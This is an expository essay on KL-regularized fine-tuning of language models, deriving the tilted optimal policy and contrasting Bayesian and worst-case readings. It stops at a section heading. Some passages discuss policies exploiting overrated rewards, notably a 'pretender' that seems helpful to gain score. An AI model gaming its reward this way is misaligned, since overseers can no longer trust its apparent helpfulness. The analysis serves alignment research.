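# KL-regularized fine-tuning read as Bayesian inference and as worst-case protection

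## What KL-regularized fine-tuning optimizes

KL-regularized fine-tuning adjusts a language model's behavior after its main training. Engineers give each output a numerical score, called a reward, and train the model to increase its average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The method spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations still include the penalty.

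Researchers explain KL-regularized fine-tuning in two ways. In the first, it performs a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the second, the KL penalty protects against mistakes in the reward. Both explanations follow from the same short derivation.

### The model, the reward and the penalty

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. It generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the token probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole reply. The theory needs only this overall probability. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, so *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) calls every language model a policy and describes generating a response as drawing a sample from it.

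The reference policy, π0, is the model before fine-tuning. According to Lambert, it is most often an instruction-tuned model, which has already been trained to imitate example answers, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned policy, π, is the model being trained.

The reward r comes from either a learned reward model or an automatic check. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and engineers fit a reward model to their choices, usually a language model altered to output a single number. The standard fit assumes that a judge prefers output i to output j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))). Judges split evenly when the rewards are equal, prefer the higher-reward output about 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1, and prefer it about 95 percent of the time when the gap is 3. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can replace the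 reward model, giving a reward of 1 if the answer matches or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. As Fan (2026) observes in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, the same objective covers both cases. In both, r is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is the quality that people want, and can differ from it.

Write E_π for an average over outputs drawn from π. The KL divergence is then

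KL(π‖π0) = E_π[log(π/π0)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is lopsided, because the average runs over the outputs of π: a policy pays heavily for producing what the reference policy almost never produces, and rather little for giving up something the reference policy sometimes produces. The full objective, for one prompt, is

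J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0)

where the penalty strength β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. A large β holds π near π0. (Several of the works below write 1/β for the same quantity; their results appear here in this convention.)

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and β = 1. C is the rarest output and has the highest reward. It might be an excellent answer that the reference policy seldom produces, or flattery that the reward model overrates. The interpretation matters because the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

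A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 3, but its divergence from the reference policy is log(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats, so its objective is −1.61. The reference policy gets a reward of only 0.12, but its divergence is zero, so its objective is 0.12. A policy that never answers B, but keeps A and C in their original proportions, has a divergence of only 0.09 nats.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, justifies the KL penalty statistically, as a way to keep the policy near the region where the reward model had training data and where the language is known to be reasonable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give another reason, which would hold even if the reward were flawless. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or spreads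 it over the texts tied for the highest score. In the example, it would answer C every time. A model that can produce only one reply to a prompt is a poor language model, even if the reply is excellent. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also treats the penalty as a precondition for a non-degenerate optimum, though some recent training recipes omit it.

### The exact optimum

The KL divergence is itself an average under π, so the objective is a single average:

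J(π) = E_π[r − β log(π/π0)]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β·E_π[log(π / (π0·exp(r/β)))]

This has nearly the form of a KL divergence between π and π0·exp(r/β). The obstacle is that π0·exp(r/β) does not sum to 1 over the outputs. Its sum is Z, the average of exp(r/β) under π0. Dividing by Z turns it into a proper distribution, the tilted policy:

π* = π0·exp(r/β) / Z

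Now replace π0·exp(r/β) in the objective by Z·π*, which is the same thing. The constant comes out of the logarithm and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π. It vanishes when π equals π* and lowers the objective everywhere else, so π* is the unique best policy and β log Z is the best attainable value. Lambert derives the result this way. Fan derives it with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1 and the strict concavity of the objective to rule out a second maximum.

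In the example, exp(r) is 1, 2.718 and 20.09 for the three outputs. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.900, 0.245 and 0.201, which sum to Z = 1.346. Dividing by that sum gives π* = (0.669, 0.182, 0.149). The tilted policy still produces A about 67% of the time, but C has risen from 1% of outputs to about 15%. The expected reward is 0.630, the divergence from π0 is 0.333 nats, and the objective is their difference, 0.297.

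Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, because the constant cancels against Z. Comparisons between outputs determine only differences in reward, so a reward model fitted to them has an arbitrary zero point, but this doesn't affect π*. The zero point can even vary from prompt to prompt, since the optimum has a separate solution for each prompt, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. The scale of the reward does affect π*, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

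Tilting multiplies the odds between any two outputs by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With a weak penalty (small β), small gaps therefore have large effects, and Dierking and colleagues worry about this where the gap reflects a slight majority of opinion. If 55 percent of judges prefer one answer to another, the corresponding gap in reward is 0.20. That gap raises the odds in favour of the majority's answer by a factor of 1.2 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.05.

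Engineers sometimes think in terms of a KL budget, which caps the divergence, instead of a KL penalty. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) covers both versions and gives an optimum of the same tilted form for each, with the budget determining β. In the example, a budget of 0.333 nats and a penalty of 1 per nat give the same policy.

Fan notes that the derivation requires β to be positive, π0 to give some probability to every output that π can produce, and the rewards to have an upper bound so that Z is finite. Mroueh points out that most reward models have no such bound, because their last step is a linear layer that can output any number. Capping the length of outputs makes Z finite anyway, but a few very rare outputs with enormous scores could still account for most of it.

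### The certainty equivalent

In decision theory, the best attainable value, β log Z, is called a certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed payoff that a decision-maker would value as much as a given gamble. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, define it as u⁻¹(E[u]), the payoff whose utility under a function u equals the gamble's average utility. With u(r) = exp(r/β) and the average taken under π0, this equals β log Z. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, also use the term for the optimal value of the regularized objective.

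In the example the certainty equivalent is log 1.346 = 0.297. If all three outputs had a reward of exactly 0.297, the best policy would be π0 itself and the objective would be 0.297. Optimizing the policy for the actual rewards of 0, 1 and 3, with a penalty of 1 per nat, gives the same value. This is higher than the reference policy's average reward of 0.12 because the policy can shift probability toward outputs with higher rewards. It is much lower than the top reward of 3 because shifting most of the probability to C would incur a large penalty. As β changes, the certainty equivalent moves between these two figures, approaching 0.12 as the penalty grows without limit and 3 as the penalty disappears.

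### How far a policy falls short

The last line of the derivation is more useful than the formula for the optimum alone because it holds for every policy. Any policy's objective equals the certainty equivalent minus β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy π*. Maximizing the objective therefore means minimizing KL(π‖π*). The table lists four policies for the example. In each row, the objective and the final column add up to 0.297, apart from rounding.

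| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL(π‖π0) | Objective | KL(π‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.177 |
| Tilted policy | 0.669, 0.182, 0.149 | 0.630 | 0.333 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Tilted policy with C removed | 0.786, 0.214, 0 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.135 | 0.162 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 3.000 | 4.605 | −1.605 | 1.902 |

Nobody can compute π* for a real language model, since Z is a sum over every possible text. But Z does not depend on π, so the identity implies that if one policy scores higher than another on reward minus penalty, it is closer to π* by exactly the difference in scores divided by β. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes from this that reward minus penalty is a sensible metric for comparing training methods.

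However, the objective can barely distinguish some policies that behave differently. The reference policy and the policy that never answers C have almost the same objective value, 0.120 against 0.135, yet the reference policy sometimes produces C and the other cannot. KL(π‖π*) averages over what π itself produces, so it increases only slightly when π omits part of the target. A training run that stops short of the optimum could end at either kind of policy, and the objective alone would hardly show which. Runs do stop short, and Fan states explicitly that the common algorithms optimize approximations to this objective and need not reach π*.

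### The inequality behind both readings

The identity holds for any function in the place of the reward. Call the function Δ. Since the divergence from the tilted policy is never negative, dropping that term leaves an upper bound, the change-of-measure inequality:

E_π[Δ] ≤ β·KL(π‖π0) + β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)]

The bound limits how large the average of Δ can become under a new policy π, using only π's divergence from the old policy π0 and how Δ behaves under π0. Suppose that C's reward of 3 in the example is entirely spurious, and let Δ be the error, so that Δ is 3 for C and 0 for A and B. The average error under the tilted policy is 0.448, which is below the right-hand side of 0.333 + log 1.191, or 0.508.

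The result is much older than language models. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) traces it to an exercise in a 1959 book by the statistician Solomon Kullback. Donsker and Varadhan gave a general version in 1976, and Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988. Learning theorists know it as the central lemma of PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how badly a trained predictor can do on new data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves it in a few lines and lists it among the tools for analysing RLHF. The inequality discards a term. *Information from coincidences* (2026) argues, in a more general setting, that keeping this term turns the bound into an equation and explains why actual losses run far below the worst case.

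Both readings of fine-tuning rest on this inequality. In the Bayesian reading, Δ is the reward, and the two sides are equal only at the tilted policy. That policy has the form of Bayes's rule, a prior multiplied by a weight and rescaled to sum to 1. In the worst-case reading, Δ is the difference between the reward used in training and an altered reward that an adversary might choose, and the inequality limits how much the alteration can lower the policy's expected reward.

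### What could tell the two readings apart

The same algebra supports both the Bayesian and the worst-case interpretations, so further algebra will not refute either. An engineer could train a model on the objective for years without having to choose between them. If the choice matters, the reason must lie outside the derivation, and there are three places to look for it.

A good account of the objective ought to help people choose β, the reference policy and the form of the reward. Korbak and colleagues, who favour the posterior reading, concede that it so far offers limited guidance on such choices.

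A reading also earns credit if it correctly predicts something about how trained models behave that people would not otherwise have expected. Korbak and colleagues report that their account is incomplete here too, because it does not yet explain why expected reward during RLHF rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy.

Either reading can support a claim that a fine-tuned model is safe, but only with added premises. The Bayesian reading requires the reference policy to be a trustworthy prior and the reward to be trustworthy evidence. The worst-case reading requires the actual errors in the reward to fall within the limits on the adversary. Whether these premises hold depends on the particular model and reward, so they can be false even when the derivation is correct.

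## The case for reading the result as a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian update needs a prior, some evidence, and the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis. In fine-tuning, the reference policy π0 can serve as the prior, because it gives every output a probability before the reward is considered. The evidence is harder to identify, because a reward model's score is not an observed event. To supply it, defenders of the posterior reading use a construction from control theory that predates today's language models.

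### Control as inference

In control as inference, control theorists assume that the agent succeeded and infer which actions it probably took, instead of asking, as they usually do, which actions would earn the most reward. Korbak (2024) derives the fine-tuning objective from this approach in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, citing versions by Todorov (2007), Kappen et al. (2012) and Levine (2018).

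The derivation attaches a yes-or-no label O, the optimality variable, to each output x. O = 1 means that the output counts as optimal, and the reward sets the probability of that label:

p(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)/β)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward meets this condition and leaves the tilted policy unchanged. In the earlier example, π0 produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Subtracting 3 gives rewards of −3, −2 and 0. With β = 1, the outputs then count as optimal with probabilities 0.050, 0.135 and 1.

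Bayes's rule gives the probability of each output, given that it counted as optimal:

p(x | O = 1) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / p(O = 1)

The denominator is the probability that an output sampled from π0 counts as optimal, here 0.067. The posterior probabilities are 0.669, 0.182 and 0.149, the same as under the tilted policy π*.

Rejection sampling is a simple way to carry out this update. We draw an output from π0 and keep it with probability exp(r/β). About one draw in fifteen is kept, and the kept outputs follow π* exactly.

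With a real language model, rejection sampling could discard nearly everything. Variational inference is the usual alternative: choose a family of distributions that is easy to work with (here, whatever the network can represent) and search it for the member closest to the posterior. The search needs a quantity that engineers can estimate. The change-of-measure inequality supplies one. Since p(O = 1) is the average of exp(r/β) under π0, putting the reward in place of Δ gives

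log p(O = 1) ≥ E_π[r]/β − KL(π‖π0)

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, a standard tool of Bayesian statistics. Multiplying it by β gives the fine-tuning objective J(π). In the example, the left-hand side is log 0.067, or −2.70, and adding back the 3 gives the certainty equivalent, 0.297.

The language-model version differs in using a pretrained model as its prior. Korbak points out that most algorithms in the neighbouring field of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning assume a uniform prior, which turns the KL penalty into a simple bonus for randomness. A uniform distribution over strings of tokens produces gibberish, whereas a pretrained model already contains grammar, facts and a good deal of human judgement, so the reward only has to adjust it.

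### The argument from collapse

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue from the equivalence that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models and that Bayesian inference is a better one. They first point out that maximizing reward alone makes the model collapse, and that better exploration would not prevent this, because the collapsed model is the correct solution to the problem as posed. They cite experiments on tasks including translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, in which models lost fluency and variety as training raised their reward.

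Korbak and colleagues argue that the spread of a model's outputs is useful even to someone who needs only one good translation. Engineers can use it to measure the model's uncertainty. The most probable output is also often poor, and methods that draw many samples and compare them can do much better.

A defender of reinforcement learning could fold the penalty into the reward, by training on

r'(x) = r(x) + β·(log π0(x) − log π(x))

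Maximizing the average of r' is the same as maximizing J. But r' is an odd reward because it depends on the policy being trained, and a text's reward falls as the policy becomes more likely to write it. Korbak and colleagues object that reinforcement learning gives no reason to choose this reward over any other, whereas the Bayesian derivation produces the penalty without further assumptions.

The Bayesian view also separates modelling, which is deciding what distribution the model ought to have, from inference, which is getting a network or a sampling procedure to approximate it. For a chatbot that must never swear, a modeller might skip the exponential and set the target to π0 with all swearing removed and the rest rescaled, which leaves the relative probabilities of clean texts unchanged. An engineer could then approximate that target by fine-tuning, or could leave the model alone and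 discard any reply that contains a swear word. If the chatbot misbehaves, the target or the approximation may be at fault, and each needs a different fix.

Korbak and colleagues end their argument with what they call a double dissociation. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimization leads to degenerate models, while divergence minimization without reinforcement learning works well. Their example of the latter is generative distributional control, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2021. Engineers first write down a target distribution π* and then train the model π to match it. This method minimizes KL(π*‖π), which averages over the target's outputs, whereas the KL-regularized objective minimizes KL(π‖π*), which averages over the model's own. Korbak and colleagues infer that KL-regularized training succeeds because of divergence minimization, not reward maximization.

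### How well the dissociation holds up

The term "double dissociation" comes from neuropsychology, where it requires two abilities and two injuries. For example, one patient loses speech but keeps memory, and the reverse is true of another. The comparison here has two ingredients to remove but only one outcome, whether the model stays fluent and varied. It could still show which ingredient matters if both halves of the comparison hold.

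The half about generative distributional control is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method stops maximizing average reward but keeps the reward information in its target distribution. In KL-regularized training, the two descriptions are equivalent, since raising J by some amount lowers β·KL(π‖π*) by the same amount. It therefore makes little sense to ask which of them explains the success. The direction of the divergence also matters. Korbak reports that Go and colleagues found in 2023 that the two directions trade alignment against diversity differently, so "divergence minimization" is too broad a category to predict how a model will turn out.

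The other half has a partial counterexample. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β set to 0. Over about a million attempts, the reward climbs while the divergence from the reference policy rises and then fluctuates, which the lecture calls a healthy shape. A defender of Korbak and colleagues can reply that collapse is a property of the optimum and that this run stopped far short of it. They can add that small training steps keep a model near its starting point and so act as a hidden penalty. Both replies are fair, but accepting them means accepting that a model can avoid ruin for a long time with no explicit penalty. In either case, curves of reward and divergence are weak evidence about variety.

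The Bayesian reading still motivates the KL penalty, which has a clean derivation from Bayes's rule but none from reinforcement learning alone. This is a reason to take the posterior reading seriously, though it doesn't establish that the reward can count as evidence.

### What the reward is evidence of

The posterior reading is most convincing when the reward is the logarithm of a real probability. Korbak explains the derivation with a case where r(x) is the log-probability that text x is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is the probability that x is inoffensive, p(O = 1) is the share of π0's output that is inoffensive, and with β = 1 the tilted policy is literally π0 conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

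If an automatic check gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), as Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*. With their default β of 0.01, that factor is about 10^43. For practical purposes, the target is then the reference policy conditioned on passing the check, and correct answers keep their original odds relative to one another.

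Learned reward models, the original application, fit the Bayesian reading worst. A score of 3 is not the log-probability of anything observed, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from the rewards in the example made the probability of the evidence 0.067, and subtracting 5 would make it 0.009. Researchers ordinarily compare rival models by how probable they make the data, but they can't use this probability that way because it depends on an arbitrary constant.

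If the rewards have no upper bound, subtracting a constant cannot make them all zero or negative, so the optimality variable cannot exist. The tilted policy π* can still be well defined if the average of exp(r/β) under π0 is finite, as it is when rewards under π0 follow a normal distribution.

The Bayesian reading partly works if we condition on a different event. Suppose a judge compares each output with a fixed rival, and the evidence is that the judge preferred the output. Under the usual comparison model, this has probability 1/(1 + exp(r_rival − r)). If the rival has a reward of 6, much higher than that of A, B or C, conditioning π0 on a win gives them probabilities of 0.674, 0.182 and 0.144. These are close to the tilted policy at β = 1, and the match becomes exact as the rival's reward grows to infinity. The tilted policy therefore describes what π0 would have written, given that a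 judge preferred it to an almost unbeatable rival. A β of 0.1 would require ten such wins, from judges whose verdicts are independent given the text. This likelihood is legitimate, but nobody collects such data.

### Updating without a likelihood

Statisticians have a more general answer that doesn't require a likelihood. *A general framework for updating belief distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2016) considers someone who has prior beliefs about an unknown quantity and a loss function measuring how badly each possible value fits the data, but no model of how the data arose. It requires that updating on one batch of data and then on another give the same result as updating on both at once. The update that meets this requirement multiplies the prior by exp(−loss), with some weight on the loss, and rescales. Ordinary Bayesian inference is the special case in which the loss is the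 negative log-likelihood. Similarly, Zellner showed in 1988 that the ordinary Bayesian posterior is the distribution that maximizes the average log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the prior.

Replacing the loss with −r and the weight with 1/β turns this generalized update into the tilted policy. Statisticians call such a distribution a Gibbs posterior, and it also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds in learning theory. Fan accordingly calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood.

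Generalized Bayes shows that updating on a reward can be coherent, but it doesn't settle what the resulting probabilities are about. In the statisticians' setting, there is a fact to learn, such as which parameter value gives the lowest loss in the long run. Each new observation adds to the total loss, and the posterior narrows. In fine-tuning, an output is something the model will produce, not a fact about the world, and the reward is a single function that does not accumulate as data is added. A reward model fitted to a million comparisons has roughly the same scale as one fitted to a thousand, so the tilted policy moves about as far in both cases. A Bayesian learning about human preferences would move further, or at least with more confidence, on the larger sample.

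The 15 percent that π* gives to C is therefore the share C receives when someone decides to update π0 on this reward at this β, not the probability that C is the best answer. The coherence argument supports the exponential form of the update but does not determine how strong the update should be.

### What fixes β

The coherence property is easy to check. Tilt π0 by a reward r1, then treat the result as the new reference policy and tilt it by r2:

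π0·exp(r1/β)·exp(r2/β) = π0·exp((r1 + r2)/β)

After rescaling, the two fine-tuning steps are equivalent to a single tilt by the sum of the rewards. Korbak builds on this to compare alignment to the layers of a wedding cake, in which each stage of training takes the previous stage's posterior as its prior and conditions the model on further evidence about what people want. Under Bayes's rule, this requires the pieces of evidence to be independent given the output. If reward models for helpfulness and for honesty both learned from the same annotators, who preferred confident answers both times, then adding the rewards counts that preference twice.

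The extreme case is to tilt twice by the same reward. In the example, a second tilt raises C from 15 percent to 72 percent, the same result as a single tilt at β = 0.5. Updating twice on one dataset is a mistake in statistics, but some engineers deliberately do the equivalent in fine-tuning. Zhang and Zhang copy the current model into the reference policy every 160 training steps, so that the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original. They prove that T exact rounds at β equal one tilt at β/T. Their runs last 8,000 steps, or fifty rounds, so the effective β would have been 0.0002 if each round had reached its target.

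With this repeated updating of the reference policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with their method averaged 46.58 percent on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 32.96 percent when the reference policy stayed fixed. This improvement need not undermine the posterior reading, even though the updating counts the same evidence fifty times. At β = 0.01 the target already puts almost no probability on wrong answers for any problem that π0 can solve at all, so the two runs had nearly the same target distribution. The gap of almost fourteen points must therefore come from inference, meaning how well training approximated that distribution, rather than from modelling.

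The result gives less support to the idea that the method works because it keeps the model close to the original. In this experiment, the model did better when its reference policy moved with it. But a fixed reference policy is not always harmful. In the same experiments, GRPO, a standard algorithm, kept its original reference policy and averaged 42.64 percent.

When r is a log-likelihood, then, β should be 1, and when r is a pass or fail, any small β will do. The theory does not determine β for learned rewards, and generalized Bayes has the same gap. Coherence alone does not determine the weight on the loss, so Bissiri, Holmes and Walker discuss several ways to calibrate it. According to the RLHF Book, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training to reach a target KL divergence. A controller raised β by up to 2 percent per step when the divergence was too high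 and lowered it by up to 2 percent when it was too low. This reverses the Bayesian order, because it sets in advance how far the beliefs will move and then adjusts the weight of the evidence to match.

### Working with the posterior directly

If fine-tuning is inference, any inference method should work, and researchers have used the posterior reading to find alternatives to the standard algorithms.

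Fan applies the idea to most of what happens to a language model after pretraining. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The best possible predictor averages over all the tasks the examples might illustrate, weighting each by how well it explains them. This average is a Bayesian posterior, and pretraining on many tasks pushes a sufficiently flexible model toward it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, can approximate the same distribution by changing the model's weights. KL-regularized training replaces the examples with a reward, and its target is the tilted policy. In Fan's account, engineers design a posterior and then project it onto a network.

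The projection can be done without reinforcement learning, by drawing outputs from π0, giving each a weight of exp(r/β), and training the model to imitate them in proportion to their weights. However, a few outputs may carry nearly all the weight. A standard measure, the effective sample size, gives the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. In the example, 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 324 at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it falls to about 19, because C now makes up most of the target but is still only one draw in a hundred. Fan uses this to explain why developers so often train a model briefly by imitation before reinforcement learning. The imitation makes good outputs common enough for the model to learn from.

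Fan also tested whether algorithms with the same target make the same updates. In experiments on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, two common policy-gradient methods produced nearly identical updates when the sampled outputs overlapped well with the target, and diverged when the overlap was poor. This agrees with the theory but is weak support for a Bayesian reading, because two algorithms that both raise the probability of highly rewarded outputs could agree without performing inference. Fan also describes the standard algorithms as approximating the projection that minimizes KL(π*‖π), but their objective minimizes KL(π‖π*). The two have the same solution only if the network can represent π* exactly. Otherwise the imitation method favors covering everything the target produces, while the reinforcement method may drop part of it.

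Others skip training the language model altogether. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) address the problem that customers cannot fine-tune companies' best models, because the companies sell access without releasing the weights. They treat such a closed model as the prior and sample from the posterior using sequential Monte Carlo. The agent runs through a task fifteen times in parallel. A small separate network, trained on earlier runs, estimates how much more reward each unfinished run will earn. At chosen moments, the procedure drops some of the unpromising runs and duplicates promising ones, which then continue independently. As the number of runs grows, the surviving ones approach samples from the tilted policy, provided the estimates are right.

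They compared this with running the agent fifteen times and keeping the best result. On an online-shopping benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 0.403 to 0.488. On a benchmark of simulated science experiments, GPT-5.1's rose from 0.533 to 0.597. On a crafting game, GPT-5.1 did worse, at 0.790 against 0.889. Hwang and colleagues suspect that it was already so good at the game that the small network had too few failures to learn from and mistakenly discarded good runs. On the science benchmark, they also compared their method with GRPO, using the same 3-billion-parameter model for both, and overtook the fully fine-tuned model once they allowed 25 runs per task. Because that result compares the best of 25 attempts with a trained policy, the method mostly moves computation from training to use rather than reducing it. Fan similarly describes the two approaches as different ways to use computation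 to reach the same posterior.

One point in favour of the posterior reading is that it led to this method, which the objective in its usual form probably would not have done. The same application also exposes a flaw in the reading.

### The optimism problem

Suppose an agent starts out equally likely to keep its money or buy a lottery ticket. Keeping the money earns a reward of 1. The ticket earns 5 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 0.25. With β = 1, conditioning on success means weighting each complete history (the choice and the draw) by exp(r).

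Keeping the money has weight 2.72. Buying a ticket has weight 0.05 × 148.4 + 0.95 × 1, or 8.37, nearly all of it from the histories in which the ticket wins. After conditioning on success, the agent buys the ticket 75 percent of the time, and a ticket holder wins 89 percent of the time. This correctly describes successful gamblers, but it is terrible advice. Conditioning changed both the agent's choices and its luck, and the agent controls only its choices, so a ticket will still win only one time in twenty.

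This can be fixed by holding the lottery's odds at their true value and letting only the agent's choices vary. Each choice then gets a weight of exp(average reward), which is 1.28 for the ticket and 2.72 for the money, so the agent buys the ticket 32 percent of the time. Levine's 2018 tutorial makes the same correction. Optimizing the KL-regularized objective also gives this result when the policy covers only the agent's own actions. Under the literal posterior, however, the ticket counts at its certainty equivalent, log 8.37 or 2.12, although its average reward is 0.25. So in a random environment the optimum of the objective and the literal posterior are different distributions, and the equivalence behind the posterior reading fails.

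This problem doesn't arise for a chatbot that writes one reply to a prompt. The only randomness is in its choice of tokens, which the policy controls, and the finished text has a definite reward. A grader whose verdicts vary from day to day would bring back a small version of the problem, since conditioning on a high grade would tilt toward days when the grader is generous. Agents that use tools do face the problem, because the policy doesn't control whether a search engine returns a helpful page, a server times out, or a customer answers.

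Hwang and colleagues define their target over whole runs and include the environment's responses in what they call the policy. Taken literally, their target therefore favours lucky runs as well as skilful ones. This does little harm in their setting, because they run the agent many times in a simulated environment and keep the best run, so any luck in that run has already occurred. It would do harm if someone trained a new model to imitate the selected runs and then had it act once, in an environment where the same luck might not recur. They list this kind of distillation as future work.

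Their implementation is also less optimistic than their theory. The exact method needs the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward), which gave the lottery ticket too high a value. To save effort, they train their small network to predict plain average future reward, which would value the ticket at 0.25, and they report that this works well compared with the more computationally demanding target. They present this as an approximation that accepts some bias, but in a random environment the bias helps by reducing the optimism.

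*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* raises a separate difficulty for agents that don't yet know their environment. Such an agent has to weigh what it will learn from an action as well as the reward it will earn. The paper shows that the popular form of control as inference can perform poorly on even very basic problems of this sort, though a small modification fixes it. The remedies for both difficulties come from decision theory, not from conditioning on success.

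### A practical device or a true conditional

Even for single replies, where the mathematics holds, people can disagree about whether they want a posterior. Alignment researchers have argued about this since Korbak and colleagues made their case, and their answers depend on what they think a fine-tuned model is for.

Some users want only the best output. Someone who asks for the shortest path through a maze has no use for a distribution over short paths. A user who asks for ten different story ideas does want variety, but then the reward should include variety, and staying close to internet text is a strange way to get it. On this view the penalty is a practical device that keeps the model exploring during training and slows its changes enough for people to update the reward model before the policy learns to exploit it. Any other way of limiting change would work as well. As rewards improved,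 engineers could relax the penalty, and an ideal system would often end up with no randomness at all.

Others want the fine-tuned model to be a true conditional of a predictive model, one that writes what the reference policy would write given that the text has some desirable property. Korbak distinguishes the theorem, which concerns the optimum of the objective, from the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, a stronger claim that the policies RLHF actually produces are best seen as conditional models. Korbak credits this hypothesis to Hubinger and colleagues (2023). People who find it attractive hope to use a powerful system as a predictor. A predictor should spread its probability over many outcomes where the world is uncertain, so staying close to the data is part of their goal.

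They also doubt that the reward will ever be good enough to maximize. People can give feedback on whether an answer looks true, but on hard questions they may not be able to judge more than that. Korbak argues that we will never be certain we have the right reward function, while ordinary human text contains a lot of information about what people value. Korbak adds that a model that stays close to this text may be easier for people to understand.

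This second argument is sound, but it isn't especially Bayesian. It justifies the penalty as protection against a faulty reward, and someone who thinks of the penalty as a practical device can fully accept it. Only the argument about prediction depends on the posterior reading, and it raises the question of which condition the training imposes.

Text with a high helpfulness score could come from a helpful writer or from one who is good at seeming helpful. Suppose the reference policy favours the sincere writer over the pretender by nine to one. If both earn the same reward, tilting leaves those odds unchanged, so the prior alone determines how much of the text comes from each. If the pretender, who is writing for the score, always earns 0.2 more, the sincere writer still accounts for 88 percent of the text at β = 1, but only 14 percent at β = 0.05.

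## The case for reading the penalty as protection against a worst-case reward

The pretender's extra 0.2 is an error in the reward. The posterior reading has no separate place for such errors because it treats the reward as evidence to update on. The worst-case reading starts from them. Its defenders imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then alters the reward, within limits, to lower what the policy receives. They credit the policy only with the reward that remains. On this reading, the KL penalty is the amount the adversary can take away.

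### The adversary in the formula

Let r be the reward used in training and let r' = r − Δ be an altered reward. If r' is the true reward, Δ(x) is the amount by which training overrates output x. A policy's expected reward under r' is E_π[r] − E_π[Δ], and the change-of-measure inequality caps the second term:

E_π[r'] ≥ E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) − β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)]

The first two terms on the right are the training objective J(π). The third depends only on the error and the reference policy, and it cannot lower the bound as long as

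E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

This condition defines the robust set, which contains every altered reward r' whose Δ satisfies it. For each reward in the set,

E_π[r'] ≥ J(π)

The guarantee holds for every policy, including one whose training stopped short of the optimum.

The guarantee is also tight. An adversary who sees π can choose Δ = β log(π/π0). The average of exp(Δ/β) under π0 is then the sum of π over all outputs, which is 1, so the choice is legal. Its average under π is β·KL(π‖π0), so it costs the policy exactly the penalty. J(π) is therefore the lowest expected reward that any member of the robust set can inflict on π, and fine-tuning solves a game:

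max_π J(π) = max_π min_r' E_π[r']

Brekelmans and colleagues reach the same game by convex duality, a technique that rewrites a curved function as the upper edge of a family of straight lines. Applied to the penalty, it gives

β·KL(π‖π0) = max_Δ { E_π[Δ] − β·(E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] − 1) }

Substituting the right-hand side into the objective introduces an adversary who may subtract any Δ from the reward, and adds a term that counts against the adversary and grows exponentially with Δ. This term is zero at the adversary's best choice of Δ. Brekelmans and colleagues use this fact to replace the term with a hard limit on Δ, which defines the robust set.

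### What the adversary can take from each output

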